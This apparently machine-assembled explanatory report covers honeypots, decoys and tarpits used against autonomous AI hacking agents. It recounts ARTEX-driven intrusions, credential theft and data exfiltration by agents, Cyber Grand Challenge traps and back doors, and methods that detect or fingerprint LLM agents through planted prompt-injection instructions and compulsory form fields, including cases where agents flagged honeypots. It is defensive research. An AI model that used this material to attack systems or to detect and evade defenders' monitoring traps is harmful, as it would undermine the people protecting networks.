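# Honeypots and cyber deception against autonomous hacking agents

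## What is a honeypot, and what changes when the intruder is an AI agent?

A honeypot is a computer system with no legitimate use, which a defender sets up so that any contact with it is suspicious. It may look like a neglected backup server or the control panel of a factory machine, but no employee or customer uses it. In their survey *SoK*, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) trace honeypots back to at least the 1980s and say defenders use them to keep attackers busy and to learn about attacks sooner and in more detail than ordinary logs allow.

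Honeypots are a form of cyber deception, the practice of misleading intruders about what a computer system contains. Long before language models, defenders had ways to deceive both human intruders and programs that follow a fixed script, such as worms. An attacking agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that runs tools in a loop to break into systems and chooses each step based on what it has just observed. It works faster than a person and more flexibly than a script, and almost everything it learns about a particular network arrives as text that the network's owner can write.

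### Traps on a small network

A firm that sells bicycle parts might have a network with a web server for orders, a customer database, a file server and a dozen laptops. An intruder who breaks into the web server will probably want the database, and will start by checking which machines respond, which files are accessible and which passwords somebody left in a configuration file.

The firm's administrator sets up a honeypot, a machine that is named as a backup server but runs nothing the firm needs. The wider term is decoy, which covers any false asset that a defender places to mislead an intruder, such as a host, a file, a web page, an account or an apparent software flaw. The administrator also leaves a file on the web server containing a honeytoken, which is a false credential or record. This one is a key that seems to open the firm's cloud storage but opens nothing, and any attempt to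 use it raises an alarm. Some vendors call a honeytoken a canary, but Bridges and colleagues note that the word is also used for whole honeypots meant to reveal a breach quickly.

A tarpit is a service built to respond slowly or endlessly, so that an attacker loses time. Each delay can be short. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) delayed each deceptive answer by two to four seconds in their experiments on web applications. A three-second delay adds ten minutes over 200 requests.

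The administrator can also put a sentence in a file telling the intruder's language model to stop or go somewhere else. This works only if a language model is reading the file. The technique is called prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Criminals use the same technique against companies' AI assistants.

The fake backup server can be more or less realistic. A low-interaction honeypot imitates only a few responses, which makes it cheap and safe, but a careful visitor soon finds that little of it works. A high-interaction honeypot is usually a real machine. It is more convincing but costs more to run, and an intruder who takes it over controls a working computer. Researchers hope that language models can reduce this trade-off by generating plausible replies without a real machine.

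### Why a touch counts as evidence

The method depends on nobody at the firm having a reason to log in to the false backup server or try the false key. An ordinary detector has to pick hostile activity out of logs where it looks much like normal work. A decoy gets almost no normal use, so there is little to confuse hostile activity with.

A decoy can miss far more intruders than a detector of unusual behaviour and still raise more reliable alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 10,000 belongs to an intruder, and that the detector flags 90% of intruders and 1% of legitimate sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it raises about 100 false alarms and one true one, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct. Now suppose that only half of all intruders touch a decoy, and that a legitimate user touches it by accident in one session in 100,000. If every touch raises an alarm, the same 10,000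 sessions produce an average of 0.5 true alarms and 0.1 false ones, so about five in six are correct. For a given share of intruder sessions, the reliability of an alarm depends on the ratio P(alarm | intruder) / P(alarm | legitimate user), which is 90 for the detector and 50,000 for the decoy.

Roh and colleagues tested how often their software mistakes innocent browsing for an attack. After each of 117 attacks on web applications containing decoys, they ran a program that imitated an ordinary visitor. The software never classed this program as a confirmed attacker. It classed it as suspect twice, both times on an application whose own broken links produced a burst of errors. But the program only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything, so the test is weak evidence about active human users.

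What an interaction with a decoy reveals also depends on where the decoy is. Amazon's MadPot, a worldwide network of honeypots open to the internet, records about two billion hostile interactions a day, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). An interaction with one of those honeypots shows that somebody is attacking machines on the internet, whereas a login to the bicycle firm's false backup server shows that somebody is already inside the network, because only machines inside can reach it. Even there, a login may become weaker evidence of an intruder as firms let their own AI assistants search through files. An assistant told to find the cloud settings could try the false key without any harmful intent.

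### The loop, and who writes its inputs

A language model by itself only turns text into text. An attacking agent is a model wrapped in a harness made up of instructions, tools, memory and a control loop. The harness sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a next step, usually a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

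Write G for the operator's goal and instructions, a₁, a₂ and so on for the agent's actions, and o₁, o₂ for the outputs that come back. The next action is then

aₜ₊₁ = M(G, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ),

where M is the model (its output also has a random element, which the formula leaves out). The operator controls G, and the a's are the model's own earlier choices. The o's come from the machines under attack, so the defender can choose them.

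On the bicycle firm's network, the agent lists the files on the web server and finds the one with the false key. It opens the file, and the key enters the record. It then tries the key, which sets off the alarm, and the reply enters the record too. The agent will probably search for another key next if the reply is a refusal, or start a download if it is a list of invented customer folders. All of this text stays in the record until the harness trims or summarises it, so a false file opened at the second step can still be part of the agent's input at the fortieth.

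A conventional scanner is less exposed to misleading text because it extracts a version number or an error code and ignores the rest. A human hacker reads the rest but knows that text on a victim's server is not an order they have to follow. A language model receives its operator's orders and the server's output as one stream of text, and has to rely on its training to tell them apart, which sometimes fails. Roh and colleagues cite experiments in which agents followed instructions injected into tool output, and others in which agents kept acting on false evidence even after identifying the trap. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that the offensive agent frameworks they examined had no explicit mechanism for judging whether a service is genuine.

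Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes an incident in which an Amazon sensor recorded what looks like this loop. The sensor imitated a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which AI systems find and call outside tools, and advertised a tool for fetching cloud credentials, among others. The visitor asked for the list of tools, called the credential tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, and tested the false credentials within ten seconds. Over 12.7 minutes it carried out 94 actions without a syntax error. It tried five ways of getting the synthetic data out, changing its method after failures. Its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy.

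Amazon has moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent, because it worked at that speed, made no typing errors and used unfamiliar tools correctly. A person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have mistyped something. A fixed script could have kept the pace but could not have called tools it wasn't written to use. Moderate confidence seems right for an inference based only on the visitor's behaviour.

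### What decoys do to people

The best evidence that deception works comes from human attackers. The Tularosa study tested 130 professional red-teamers, who are hired to test organisations' security by attacking their systems. The network either had decoys or did not, and participants either were or were not told that deception might be present. This two-by-two design separates the effect of the decoys from the effect of suspicion. In their summary of the study, Cordeiro and colleagues report that attackers who were merely told there might be deception made less progress and spent more effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys. The summary does not give the size of the effect.

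Exercises on that scale are expensive, and researchers who put a honeypot on the internet have to wait for attackers, so Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) built *Honeyquest*, a questionnaire that measures how enticing a decoy is. They showed 47 people the kind of text an attacker sees while exploring a web application, such as a file listing, a configuration file or the headers of a server's response. Participants could put exploit marks on lines they would attack and trap marks on lines they would avoid, in order of preference, or mark nothing. Some texts were harmless, some contained one of 19 real security risks, and others contained one of 25 deception techniques, such as a file of fake keys in a home directory.

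A participant counted as falling for a trap if they marked a deceptive line to exploit. The researchers also tested how often participants who marked both a decoy and something else for attack put the decoy first, compared with the roughly half expected if decoys had no special pull. Their main result was that the risk of a participant finding a true weakness fell by about 22% on average when deception was present.

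That is a finding about attention on paper. A mark costs nothing, no alarm follows it, and nobody in the study broke into anything. The answer sheet also gave the game away, since a person who can mark traps knows that there may be traps, which puts these participants closer to Tularosa's warned group than to an unsuspecting burglar. (The format needs no live system, and researchers have since put the questionnaire to language models.)

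Fatigue and discouragement probably do not carry over from human attackers to agents. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) describes an attack on East Asian universities with Cairn, another open-source framework, whose operator supplied only target addresses and the goal of getting in. The agents ran 148 series of operations against one university's database over about 16 hours, and tried more than 30,000 combinations of credentials against another university's server in over six hours. Both attempts failed, and a human would surely have given up much earlier. Defenders can no longer rely on a tarpit to bore the attacker, but the delay still uses computing time and adds to the operator's model fees.

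An AI agent may be less cautious about honeypots than a human attacker. Bridges and colleagues point out that the possibility of a honeypot gives an attacker reason to check before using a secret technique, because the technique loses its value once a defender has recorded it. An agent that writes new attack code for each target has less to lose from being recorded. Suspicion also slowed Tularosa's red-teamers, but an agent's closest equivalent to suspicion is an instruction that its operator can add or delete.

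Decoys may still divert AI agents, but differently from how they divert people. Honeyquest's participants could examine only one thing at a time, so they had to choose an order. A framework that runs several agents at once can follow the false key and the real flaw together, so the decoy diverts it much less. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in November 2026 that current frameworks interact with almost everything they find, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). A decoy can still raise an alarm against such an intruder if it is within reach, and it hardly needs to be enticing.

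### ARTEX

By the autumn of 2026, criminals and state-backed groups were using AI agents to attack real organisations, and ARTEX was the framework that drew the most attention. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in late July as a tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX has no model of its own. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, it gives a language model a command shell, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that splits an intrusion into tasks for several agents. Google's threat researchers saw extortion gangs and other groups using it from late August.

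Microsoft's report of 21 October attributed a much larger campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, which had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September. Brute force contributed little, and Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that automated password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed logins at eight organisations and no successful ones. The damage came from credentials stolen from ConnectWise, a company that supplies software for managing other firms' IT, which the agents used to attempt sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer organisations. The security firm Huntress counted more than 300 organisations where sign-ins succeeded. Some accounts wrongly report all the attempts as successful, including the FBI's alert of 13 November as relayed by The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns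 ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). In several attacks, Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

Autumn-27 took the code down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but people kept using it because copies and a commercial version were still in circulation. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

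People still directed much of this activity. CrowdStrike, a security company, recovered transcripts in which an operator gave ARTEX's agents orders in Chinese during a campaign against more than 200 organisations. The agents' advantage was speed. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) repeats a CrowdStrike executive's figures of up to 40 commands an hour for manual hacking and more than 1,500 for ARTEX. Agents have also begun to carry out parts of the process with full autonomy. In November Google described a different framework, found on a criminal's exposed server, that compared software before and after a security patch to identify the flaw, then wrote and launched an exploit. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google as calling this the first such automation "without a human in the loop".

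ARTEX has two properties that help defenders who use decoys. Its default settings don't conceal its activity, so its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. It also retains memory between jobs. When Roh and colleagues ran one copy of ARTEX against many test applications, its tools returned records from other tasks in 147 of 176 runs. This suggests that a false finding planted on one network could turn up in an attack on another.

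Decoys have already caught AI agents in real attacks. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's MadPot sensors, posing as services that give access to language models, received requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' working memory. In the largest campaign in those records, agents stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for further theft. The most likely explanation for the leak is that a harness has to send its record to a model at every step, and these agents seem to have mistaken Amazon's decoys for free models and sent the record there.

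## How were automated attackers deceived before language models?

Before language models, defenders deceived automated attackers by exploiting the assumptions built into each program. A worm, which copies itself from one machine to the next, is written on the assumption that a machine that accepts a connection will then exchange data. In 2001, while the Code Red worm was spreading, Tom Liston wrote an early tarpit called LaBrea, which answers for unused addresses on a network. When a worm tries to connect to one, LaBrea accepts the connection and then signals that it can't receive data yet. Under the internet's standard rules, the worm's computer has to wait and check again periodically. If a worm tries 100 addresses at once and LaBrea holds all 100 connections, the worm stops spreading from that computer. But the worm's author can defeat LaBrea by making the worm drop any connection that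 stalls for a few seconds.

### Moving an attacker to a copy

Later designs let an attack run on a copy of the service. In 2005 Anagnostakis and colleagues proposed the shadow honeypot. A detector looks for unusual requests to a real service, such as the bicycle firm's order page, and sends them to a copy with extra checks for attacks. If the request is an attack, the copy discards its effects. If it is an odd order from a customer, the copy completes it, and the customer notices a short delay at most. The firm can therefore make the detector very sensitive without losing orders.

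Honey-patches, which Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2014, need no such detector. An ordinary security patch checks for input that would exploit a known flaw and refuses it, which also shows the attacker that the flaw has been fixed. A honey-patch makes the same check but moves the attacker's session to a decoy copy that still has the flaw. The exploit works there, and the attacker finds false files while the defender watches. As Araujo explains in his doctoral thesis, failed attacks look successful, so attackers can't tell which of the systems they probe are vulnerable.

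A honey-patch diverts very few legitimate users to the decoy, because customers almost never send an exploit for a known flaw by accident. But it offers no protection against a flaw that nobody has discovered. A shadow honeypot can catch an attack on such a flaw if the request looks unusual enough. Roh and colleagues have since used a similar arrangement against language-model agents.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

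The first large contest between automated attackers took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had invited teams to build machines that could find, exploit and patch software flaws without human help. More than 100 teams showed interest and seven reached the final. DARPA gave each finalist 64 servers and let nobody touch them during about ten hours of play. According to *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style*, DARPA's account of the day, the organisers left the cables in view so that the audience could see there were no hidden inputs.

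The machines received 82 sets of unfamiliar programs over 96 rounds, only in the compiled form that a processor runs, without the source code. All seven searched for flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Their fuzzer, AFL, records which parts of the program each input reaches and makes further changes to the inputs that reach new parts. Fuzzing is fast, but random changes almost never satisfy a check such as a password. Most of the machines therefore also used symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves equations to find a value that passes the check.

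To prove that a program was vulnerable, a machine had to crash it in a controlled way or extract four bytes of secret data from it. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who helped to design the scoring, give the formula for each program in each round as

score = A × S × E.

A, for availability, ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch slowed the program down or broke some of its functions. S, for security, was 2 if no rival broke into the machine's copy of the program in that round and 1 otherwise. E rewarded attack and was 1 + k/6, where k was how many of the six rivals' copies the machine broke into. A machine that kept its program working, kept everyone out and broke into two rivals' copies scored 1 × 2 × 1.33, or about 2.67. A machine that did nothing and suffered no break-in scored 2.

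Patching a program reduced A to 0 for one round. An unpatched program that nobody had broken into earned 2 points a round, so patching it as a precaution lost its owner 2 points. A break-in lost the owner 1 point a round. A precautionary patch was therefore worthwhile only if it prevented more than two rounds of break-ins, ignoring the points rivals would have earned from them.

During the lost round, rivals could download the patched program. DARPA wanted the machines to look for flaws in each other's patches, although Price and colleagues found no sign that any team exploited a flaw that another had accidentally introduced. The rule also let each team put whatever it liked in front of its rivals' analysis tools. Teams also had to worry that a rival could copy a good patch and install it as its own.

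### Traps inside the patches

*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes in detail what the team's machine, Mechanical Phish, put into its patches. The team, from a security laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, finished third.

Some of the added code hindered analysis by checking whether the program was running inside an emulator (software that imitates another computer) and by triggering a bug that made one popular emulator hang forever. Other code rewrote itself as it ran, or multiplied the possible paths through the program so that symbolic execution would run out of time and memory.

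Mechanical Phish also planted fake vulnerabilities as bait. One piece of code sent the secret data to an output that rivals could not read during the game. A rival's software, running its own test copy of the program, might detect this as a leak and build an exploit that could never score. Another piece imitated a back door that appeared to give an attacker control of the program. It scrambled the attacker's values with a random number before using them, which prevented the attacker from gaining control.

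Each patch also had a real back door, in case a rival installed the patch as its own. The back door opened only to an attacker that could solve a puzzle. Shellphish had worked out every answer beforehand, but a rival could not have found one within the game's ten-second limit. Price and colleagues learned from interviews after the final that several teams had planted such back doors. No machine ever installed a rival's back-doored patch, so the back doors earned no points.

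The code that hindered analysis may have had more effect by discouraging teams from examining rivals' patches than by disrupting their tools. Team Shellphish thought these patches were too dangerous to examine closely because analysis tools were so easy to crash or clog. They restricted Mechanical Phish to a quick look and knew of no team that did more. The one system the code certainly disrupted was the organisers' own display, which froze during the live show while visualising an attempted exploit against one of Shellphish's patched programs (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018, *Mechanical Phish*).

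### The honeypot in the final

The trap with the clearest effect on rivals was a false flaw that one team, which Price and colleagues do not name, put in most of its patched programs. It was a simple buffer overflow, in which overlong input spills into neighbouring memory. The flawed code could run in common analysis software but not on the competition's hardware, because the two handled one processor instruction differently. A rival's tools therefore found the flaw easily and confirmed that an exploit worked, but the exploit did nothing in the competition. Price and colleagues call the trap a honeypot, but in this report's terms it is a decoy vulnerability inside a real service.

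Several rivals built exploits for the decoy flaw. Since the flaw existed only in the patched programs, those machines must have analysed their rivals' patches at least lightly, which suggests that not every team shared Shellphish's fear of doing so. *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event* (Thompson, 2018) found that some machines gave up working exploits to attack the decoy instead. This is stronger evidence that the decoy worked than wasted effort alone, because those machines also stopped scoring with the exploits they gave up.

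The machines used crude strategies and didn't reliably keep exploits that worked, so a decoy could lead a machine to abandon an attack that was earning points. Price and colleagues describe one machine that made a similar mistake without any bait. When it had no working exploit, it guessed at the secret data at random, and at least twice it replaced a successful exploit with such guesses.

Thompson reports that the honeypot also crashed its owner's service many times, lowering the service's availability score, apparently because of a bug in the code that steered execution towards or away from the false flaw. This risk comes from putting a decoy inside a working program, since a separate decoy server can fail without harming anyone.

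Attackers could also use decoys. Failed exploits carried no penalty, and a machine could launch up to ten attempts per round against each program run by each rival. A few teams launched generic attacks whenever they had nothing better. Price and colleagues point out that this traffic used up defenders' resources and could hide genuine attacks.

### Did deception change the result?

Deception probably did little to change the final ranking. The machines proved only 20 of the 82 sets of programs vulnerable, and a trap could save points only where a rival would otherwise have broken in. Teams could also deploy traps only inside patches, and they lost a round of points for every patch. Shellphish had expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, so it patched every set it could, 78 of the 82. It then had to withdraw 17 of those patches because they broke the program or made it too slow.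 The team estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime after patching.

After the final, Team Shellphish recalculated their score under other strategies:

| Strategy for Mechanical Phish | Score | Place |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patch every program possible (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch only after launching its own exploit | 271,506 | 1st |
| Never patch and never attack | 255,678 | 3rd |

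The team's machine would have scored slightly higher if it had done nothing all day. It would have gained 12,613 points by never patching, which would also have meant planting no traps. These recalculations assume that rivals would have played the same way, except that any exploit used against another machine would also have worked against the team's unpatched programs.

Mechanical Phish lost secret data on 12 sets of programs, fewer than any other machine. It is impossible to tell from the final whether the traps contributed to this, because the same patches contained hardening that stopped many exploits from working, and nobody played a version with the hardening but without the traps.

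The winner, ForAllSecure's Mayhem, scored 270,042 points. By Team Shellphish's count, it patched only ten programs, so it had few places to hide traps for rivals, and such traps can hardly explain its victory. Mayhem broke down about halfway through and was offline for most of the second half. It still won, partly because an inactive machine kept collecting up to 2 points per program per round without losing any points for patching.

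### False bugs and blinded fuzzers

The honeypot in the final was one false flaw repeated across many programs. In *Chaff Bugs*, Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt (2018) proposed adding thousands of false flaws. Their software inserts bugs that an attacker can trigger but cannot use to take control. Some overflow into memory that the program never uses again. In others, the program restricts the overflowing values so tightly that they can at most cause a crash.

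Chaff bugs are meant to waste the time an attacker spends between finding a bug and exploiting it. If a program contains N chaff bugs and r real ones, an attacker who cannot tell them apart and examines them in random order will go through an average of N/(r + 1) chaff bugs before reaching a real one. With 1,000 chaff bugs and four real ones, that is 200 chaff bugs, or 100 hours at half an hour each. If a tool could discard 99% of the chaff, ten chaff bugs would remain, and the attacker would examine an average of two, which would take one hour. The defence therefore depends mainly on how hard the chaff is to recognise.

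Hu and colleagues added thousands of non-exploitable bugs to real software, including the web server nginx and the audio library libFLAC, without harming its normal functions. The tools that security researchers use to sort crashes by likely exploitability classified these bugs as exploitable. This is good evidence that the bugs could mislead an automated system that relies on such tools. The test doesn't show how long they would fool a determined attacker, because nobody in it tried to build a filter for them.

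Chaff bugs also make a program easier to crash. That may be tolerable for a web server that restarts a failed process within moments, but not for the software in a medical device. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents decoy vulnerabilities built for language models and classes chaff bugs as a defence against human attackers. But Hu and colleagues also had in mind machines like those of the Grand Challenge.

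Other researchers tried to stop fuzzers from finding bugs. A fuzzer depends on running a program very quickly, learning which inputs reach new code, and noticing crashes. *AntiFuzz* (Güler et al., 2019) interferes with all three. It slows the program down on malformed input, adds meaningless code so that almost any input seems to reach something new, and hides crashes by making the program appear to exit normally. To counter symbolic execution, it compares scrambled versions of values instead of the values themselves, so a tool can detect that an input has failed a check but has no practical way to calculate one that would pass.

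Jung and colleagues took a similar approach in *Fuzzification* (2019). They added delays to parts of the program that ordinary users rarely reach but fuzzers reach constantly, for much the same reason that an administrator puts a decoy where employees don't need to go. Fuzzers found 70.3% fewer paths through real programs and 93.0% fewer crashes. On a standard set of programs with deliberately inserted bugs, they found 67.5% fewer of those bugs.

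These reductions are large, and the developer loses little because it can fuzz its own unprotected version and release only the protected one. But the bugs are still there. An attacker who finds and removes the added code can fuzz the program as before, and one with more computers can run the fuzzer for longer. Anti-fuzzing therefore delays attackers, which is most valuable if the developer uses the time to find and fix the bugs first.

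### Decoys in simulated networks

A fuzzer looks for flaws in one program, whereas an intruder on a company's network has to decide which machine to attack next. Before language models could do this, researchers trained attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns to favour those that earned higher rewards. This takes thousands of attempts, so the training happens in a simulator, such as CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021. It represents a network as a set of connected machines with listed properties, weaknesses and stored passwords, and rewards the attacker for taking over valuable machines.

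Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021) added honeypots and other decoys to CyberBattleSim and ran attackers trained in this way against them. They found that an attacker's progress depended on the number and position of the decoys. Position matters because a decoy can only mislead an attacker that can reach it. For example, a decoy next to the attacker's starting point can waste its first moves.

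An attacker of this kind can also learn to avoid a decoy without having any concept of a trap. If a decoy stays in the same place through thousands of training runs and never yields a reward, the attacker will learn to ignore it, as it would any other machine with nothing worth stealing. That learned behavior may be useless on another network, or on the same network after the administrator moves the decoy. Training the attacker on networks where the decoys move would be a harder test for the defender, because the attacker could then learn to recognize properties the decoys share.

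In the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions that defence researchers from allied countries began in 2021, the defender did most of the learning. Entrants to the second challenge built programs to protect a simulated network. These programs could clean infected machines and place decoy services on machines. An attack on a decoy would fail and raise an alarm. The opponents followed fixed strategies. One headed straight for the most important server, and another explored the network more widely. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a program can learn to place decoys than of how a learning attacker would respond to them.

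Decoys also deceive attackers more easily in simulators than on real networks. A simulator's designer decides what the attacker can observe, so a false server can look identical to a real one because both have the same entry in a table. On a real network, a false server has to reply believably to every request the intruder sends.

### Attackers that could not read

None of these attackers understood text. A fuzzer could change the letters of a file name and record that the program then behaved differently, but it could not infer that a file called "payroll" was more likely to hold valuable data than one called "qzxv". If Shellphish had stated in its patches that the back door was false, its rivals' machines would have processed the statement only as more bytes.

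To mislead such an attacker, a defender had to fake whatever the attacker measured, such as an open connection, a crash, a leak of secret data or a reward. This required detailed knowledge of the attacker's tools. The honeypot in the final worked because common analysis software differed from the competition's hardware in one small respect, and Shellphish's trick for freezing an emulator relied on a bug in that emulator. Neither would have worked against a rival using different software.

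The machines' inability to understand what they were attacking also limited them as attackers. Shortly after the final, Shellphish's human members competed at the DEF CON hacking conference with help from Mechanical Phish. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that the machine recorded the inputs people used while they looked for flaws in each program, and started its own search from those inputs. It then got much deeper into the programs and found flaws it could not have found alone. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish building on human input. People could work out what a program was for and use it accordingly, while the machine alone could only vary the input and monitor the result.

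## How can a server tell that a language model is attacking it?

A language model, unlike a worm or a fuzzer, understands the text it finds on a server. A defender can therefore leave an instruction where an intruder will read it, then check whether the intruder obeys. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) tried this on the open internet for Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities.

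### Instructions that only a reader would follow

Reworr and Volkov adapted Cowrie, an open-source honeypot that imitates a server accepting logins over SSH, the usual way to control a remote machine by typing commands. They added instructions for language models to its greeting, the output of common commands and some of its files. A scripted bot usually ignores these instructions, but an attacking agent may act on them.

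The first instruction was to do something harmless that no operator would have asked for, such as entering an invented command. In one version the command had to include the name of the first US president, so a script that just copied text from the screen would fail. A visitor that complied then saw a second instruction asking about its original purpose on the server. The researchers saved this question for the second step because, in trials with a hacking agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, attempts to extract the operator's instructions had worked less often than requests for a small extra task.

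A person can also read such a message and follow its instruction, so Reworr and Volkov timed the replies. Their own agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed alone would not have identified agents. The researchers called a visitor that obeyed the instruction a potential agent, and one that obeyed it at machine speed a confirmed agent.

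The honeypot ran on ten internet addresses in various countries. It had domain names that suggested sensitive government systems, and it was listed in search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential agents.

One of these visitors had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and obeyed the first instruction but never revealed its operator's instructions. Another obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think the second visitor was probably a person who happened to comply.

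By December 2025, Palisade Research's public *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 are attempts, so there may have been fewer agents. They came from seven addresses. Three of those addresses made ten of the attempts, and none of those ten was confirmed. The three confirmed attempts each came from a different address.

### Eight detections in eight million attempts

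The expected number of false detections is the number of attempts multiplied by the fraction the test wrongly flags. Palisade had eight detections in 8,130,731 attempts. An error rate of one in a million would produce about 8.1 false detections, which could account for all eight without a single real agent. At one in ten million, the expected number would be about 0.8, and most of the eight would probably be real.

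Nobody has measured the error rate that precisely. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in ten million would require about 30 million attempts by visitors known not to be agents, with no false detections. That is more than three times the trial's total traffic.

The errors are not random, so the result is more credible than the arithmetic alone suggests. A script that cannot interpret language will almost never supply a president's name unless its author included it. The simpler instructions contain the required command, so they give less protection against a script that sends words from the screen back to the server. People are a more likely source of false detections, but the timing check should exclude most of them. The three confirmed attempts are therefore much better evidence than the other 11. But "confirmed" only means that a visitor passed both checks, and a person with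 a prepared reply could also pass them.

The test also misses some agents. An agent that ignores the planted instruction is not counted, and one that pauses to reason, as the visitor to Amazon's fake tool server did, may look like a person. The true number of agents that visited could therefore be higher or lower than eight.

Palisade recorded six more potential agents in the next 8.5 million interactions, slightly fewer per million than before. The numbers are too small to tell whether agents were rare on SSH servers in 2025 or had become better at ignoring planted instructions.

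### Making the intruder fill in a form

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, which works even if the agent ignores planted instructions. The title refers to the Book of Judges, in which people gave away where they came from by saying "Sibboleth" instead of "Shibboleth". The researchers' fake services require an intruder to enter something revealing before it can reach its goal. The researchers wanted to identify the model driving an attack and the harness around it, using only what reaches the server.

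One of their traps, like Amazon's sensor, imitates a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It appears to hold keys and database credentials for electricity substations. MCP has an optional feature that lets a server request text from the visitor's own model. The trap makes this feature compulsory and does not open a session until the visitor names its model.

Once the session is open, the agent requests a substation's credentials. The server first requires routine documents, including a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change, and it rejects very short or repeated answers. It releases false credentials after accepting the last document. By then the defender has a declared model name and several samples of the model's writing.

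The researchers compared this method with a planted instruction asking for the same information. Five models attacked the false server. The agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs with the compulsory field, and in none of 30 with the planted instruction. They sent 27 messages to the address in the instruction, but these were empty or contained a placeholder or a false name.

The planted instruction also made agents suspicious. Every agent that saw it called it a prompt injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs analysed for suspicion, the agent went on to call the machine a honeypot. The researchers excluded other runs from this analysis because the agents had found the word "trap" in the name of a laboratory machine. No agent treated the compulsory field as hostile during the attack. A compulsory form field is therefore a better way to question an agent, although a reply to a planted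 instruction can still suggest that a language model has read it.

### How informative is an answer?

Pasquini and colleagues call each action that takes input from the visitor a gate. Opening a web page is a gate, and so is filling in a registration form, but the form reveals more about who is filling it in. They define the discriminative power of a gate g as

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A_c), g(A_c′))],

where c and c′ are two different combinations of model and harness, and E is the average over all such pairs. The term g(A_c) is the probability distribution of what an agent with combination c enters at the gate. TV is the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q, which is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over every possible entry x.

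Suppose one model enters "admin" as a user name 70% of the time and "root" 30% of the time, while another enters "admin" 40% of the time and "root" 60% of the time. The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. If both models are equally common and the defender sees one login, the best possible guess about which model made it is right (1 + 0.3)/2 = 65% of the time. That guess would be right half the time at a distance of 0 and always right at a distance of 1.

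δ is an average over pairs of models, so it can understate how well a gate recognises one particular model. Fifteen models form 105 pairs. A gate that always identifies one model but cannot tell the other 14 apart separates only 14 of those pairs, so it scores 14/105, or about 0.13.

The researchers could not calculate δ directly, so they estimated it by simulating attacks. One AI agent designed a trap, and agents running five models attacked it. Another agent tried to sort the recorded attacks by model. The researchers also had the attackers interviewed afterwards about whether they suspected a honeypot, and used the answers to revise the trap. The five models were the hardest to tell apart in a panel of 15, and the researchers later measured accuracy on that same panel, so the traps may work less well on models outside it.

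### What agents declare and how they write

Agents often gave several names. xAI's Grok 4.6 sent one server 123 opening messages under 69 different names and gave its true name only once. Thirteen of the 15 models identified themselves at least once as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model, perhaps because its name is common in training data. Pasquini and colleagues therefore keep a list of retired models and placeholder names, and accept the first plausible name not on it. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

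If no acceptable name arrives, they turn to the writing. Their software breaks the text into fragments of two to five characters, gives more weight to rarer ones, and averages the results into a single list of numbers, f. It has a similar list, Tₘ, for each known model m, made from earlier simulated attacks. It then chooses the model with the largest value of

cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ),

where μ is the average over the stored attacks and the cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Adding a new model takes only a few recorded attacks. But a model with no stored examples will get the name of whichever known model writes most like it.

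The table shows the share of attacks in which each method correctly identified which of 15 models was responsible, when the training data included every model, harness and type of task.

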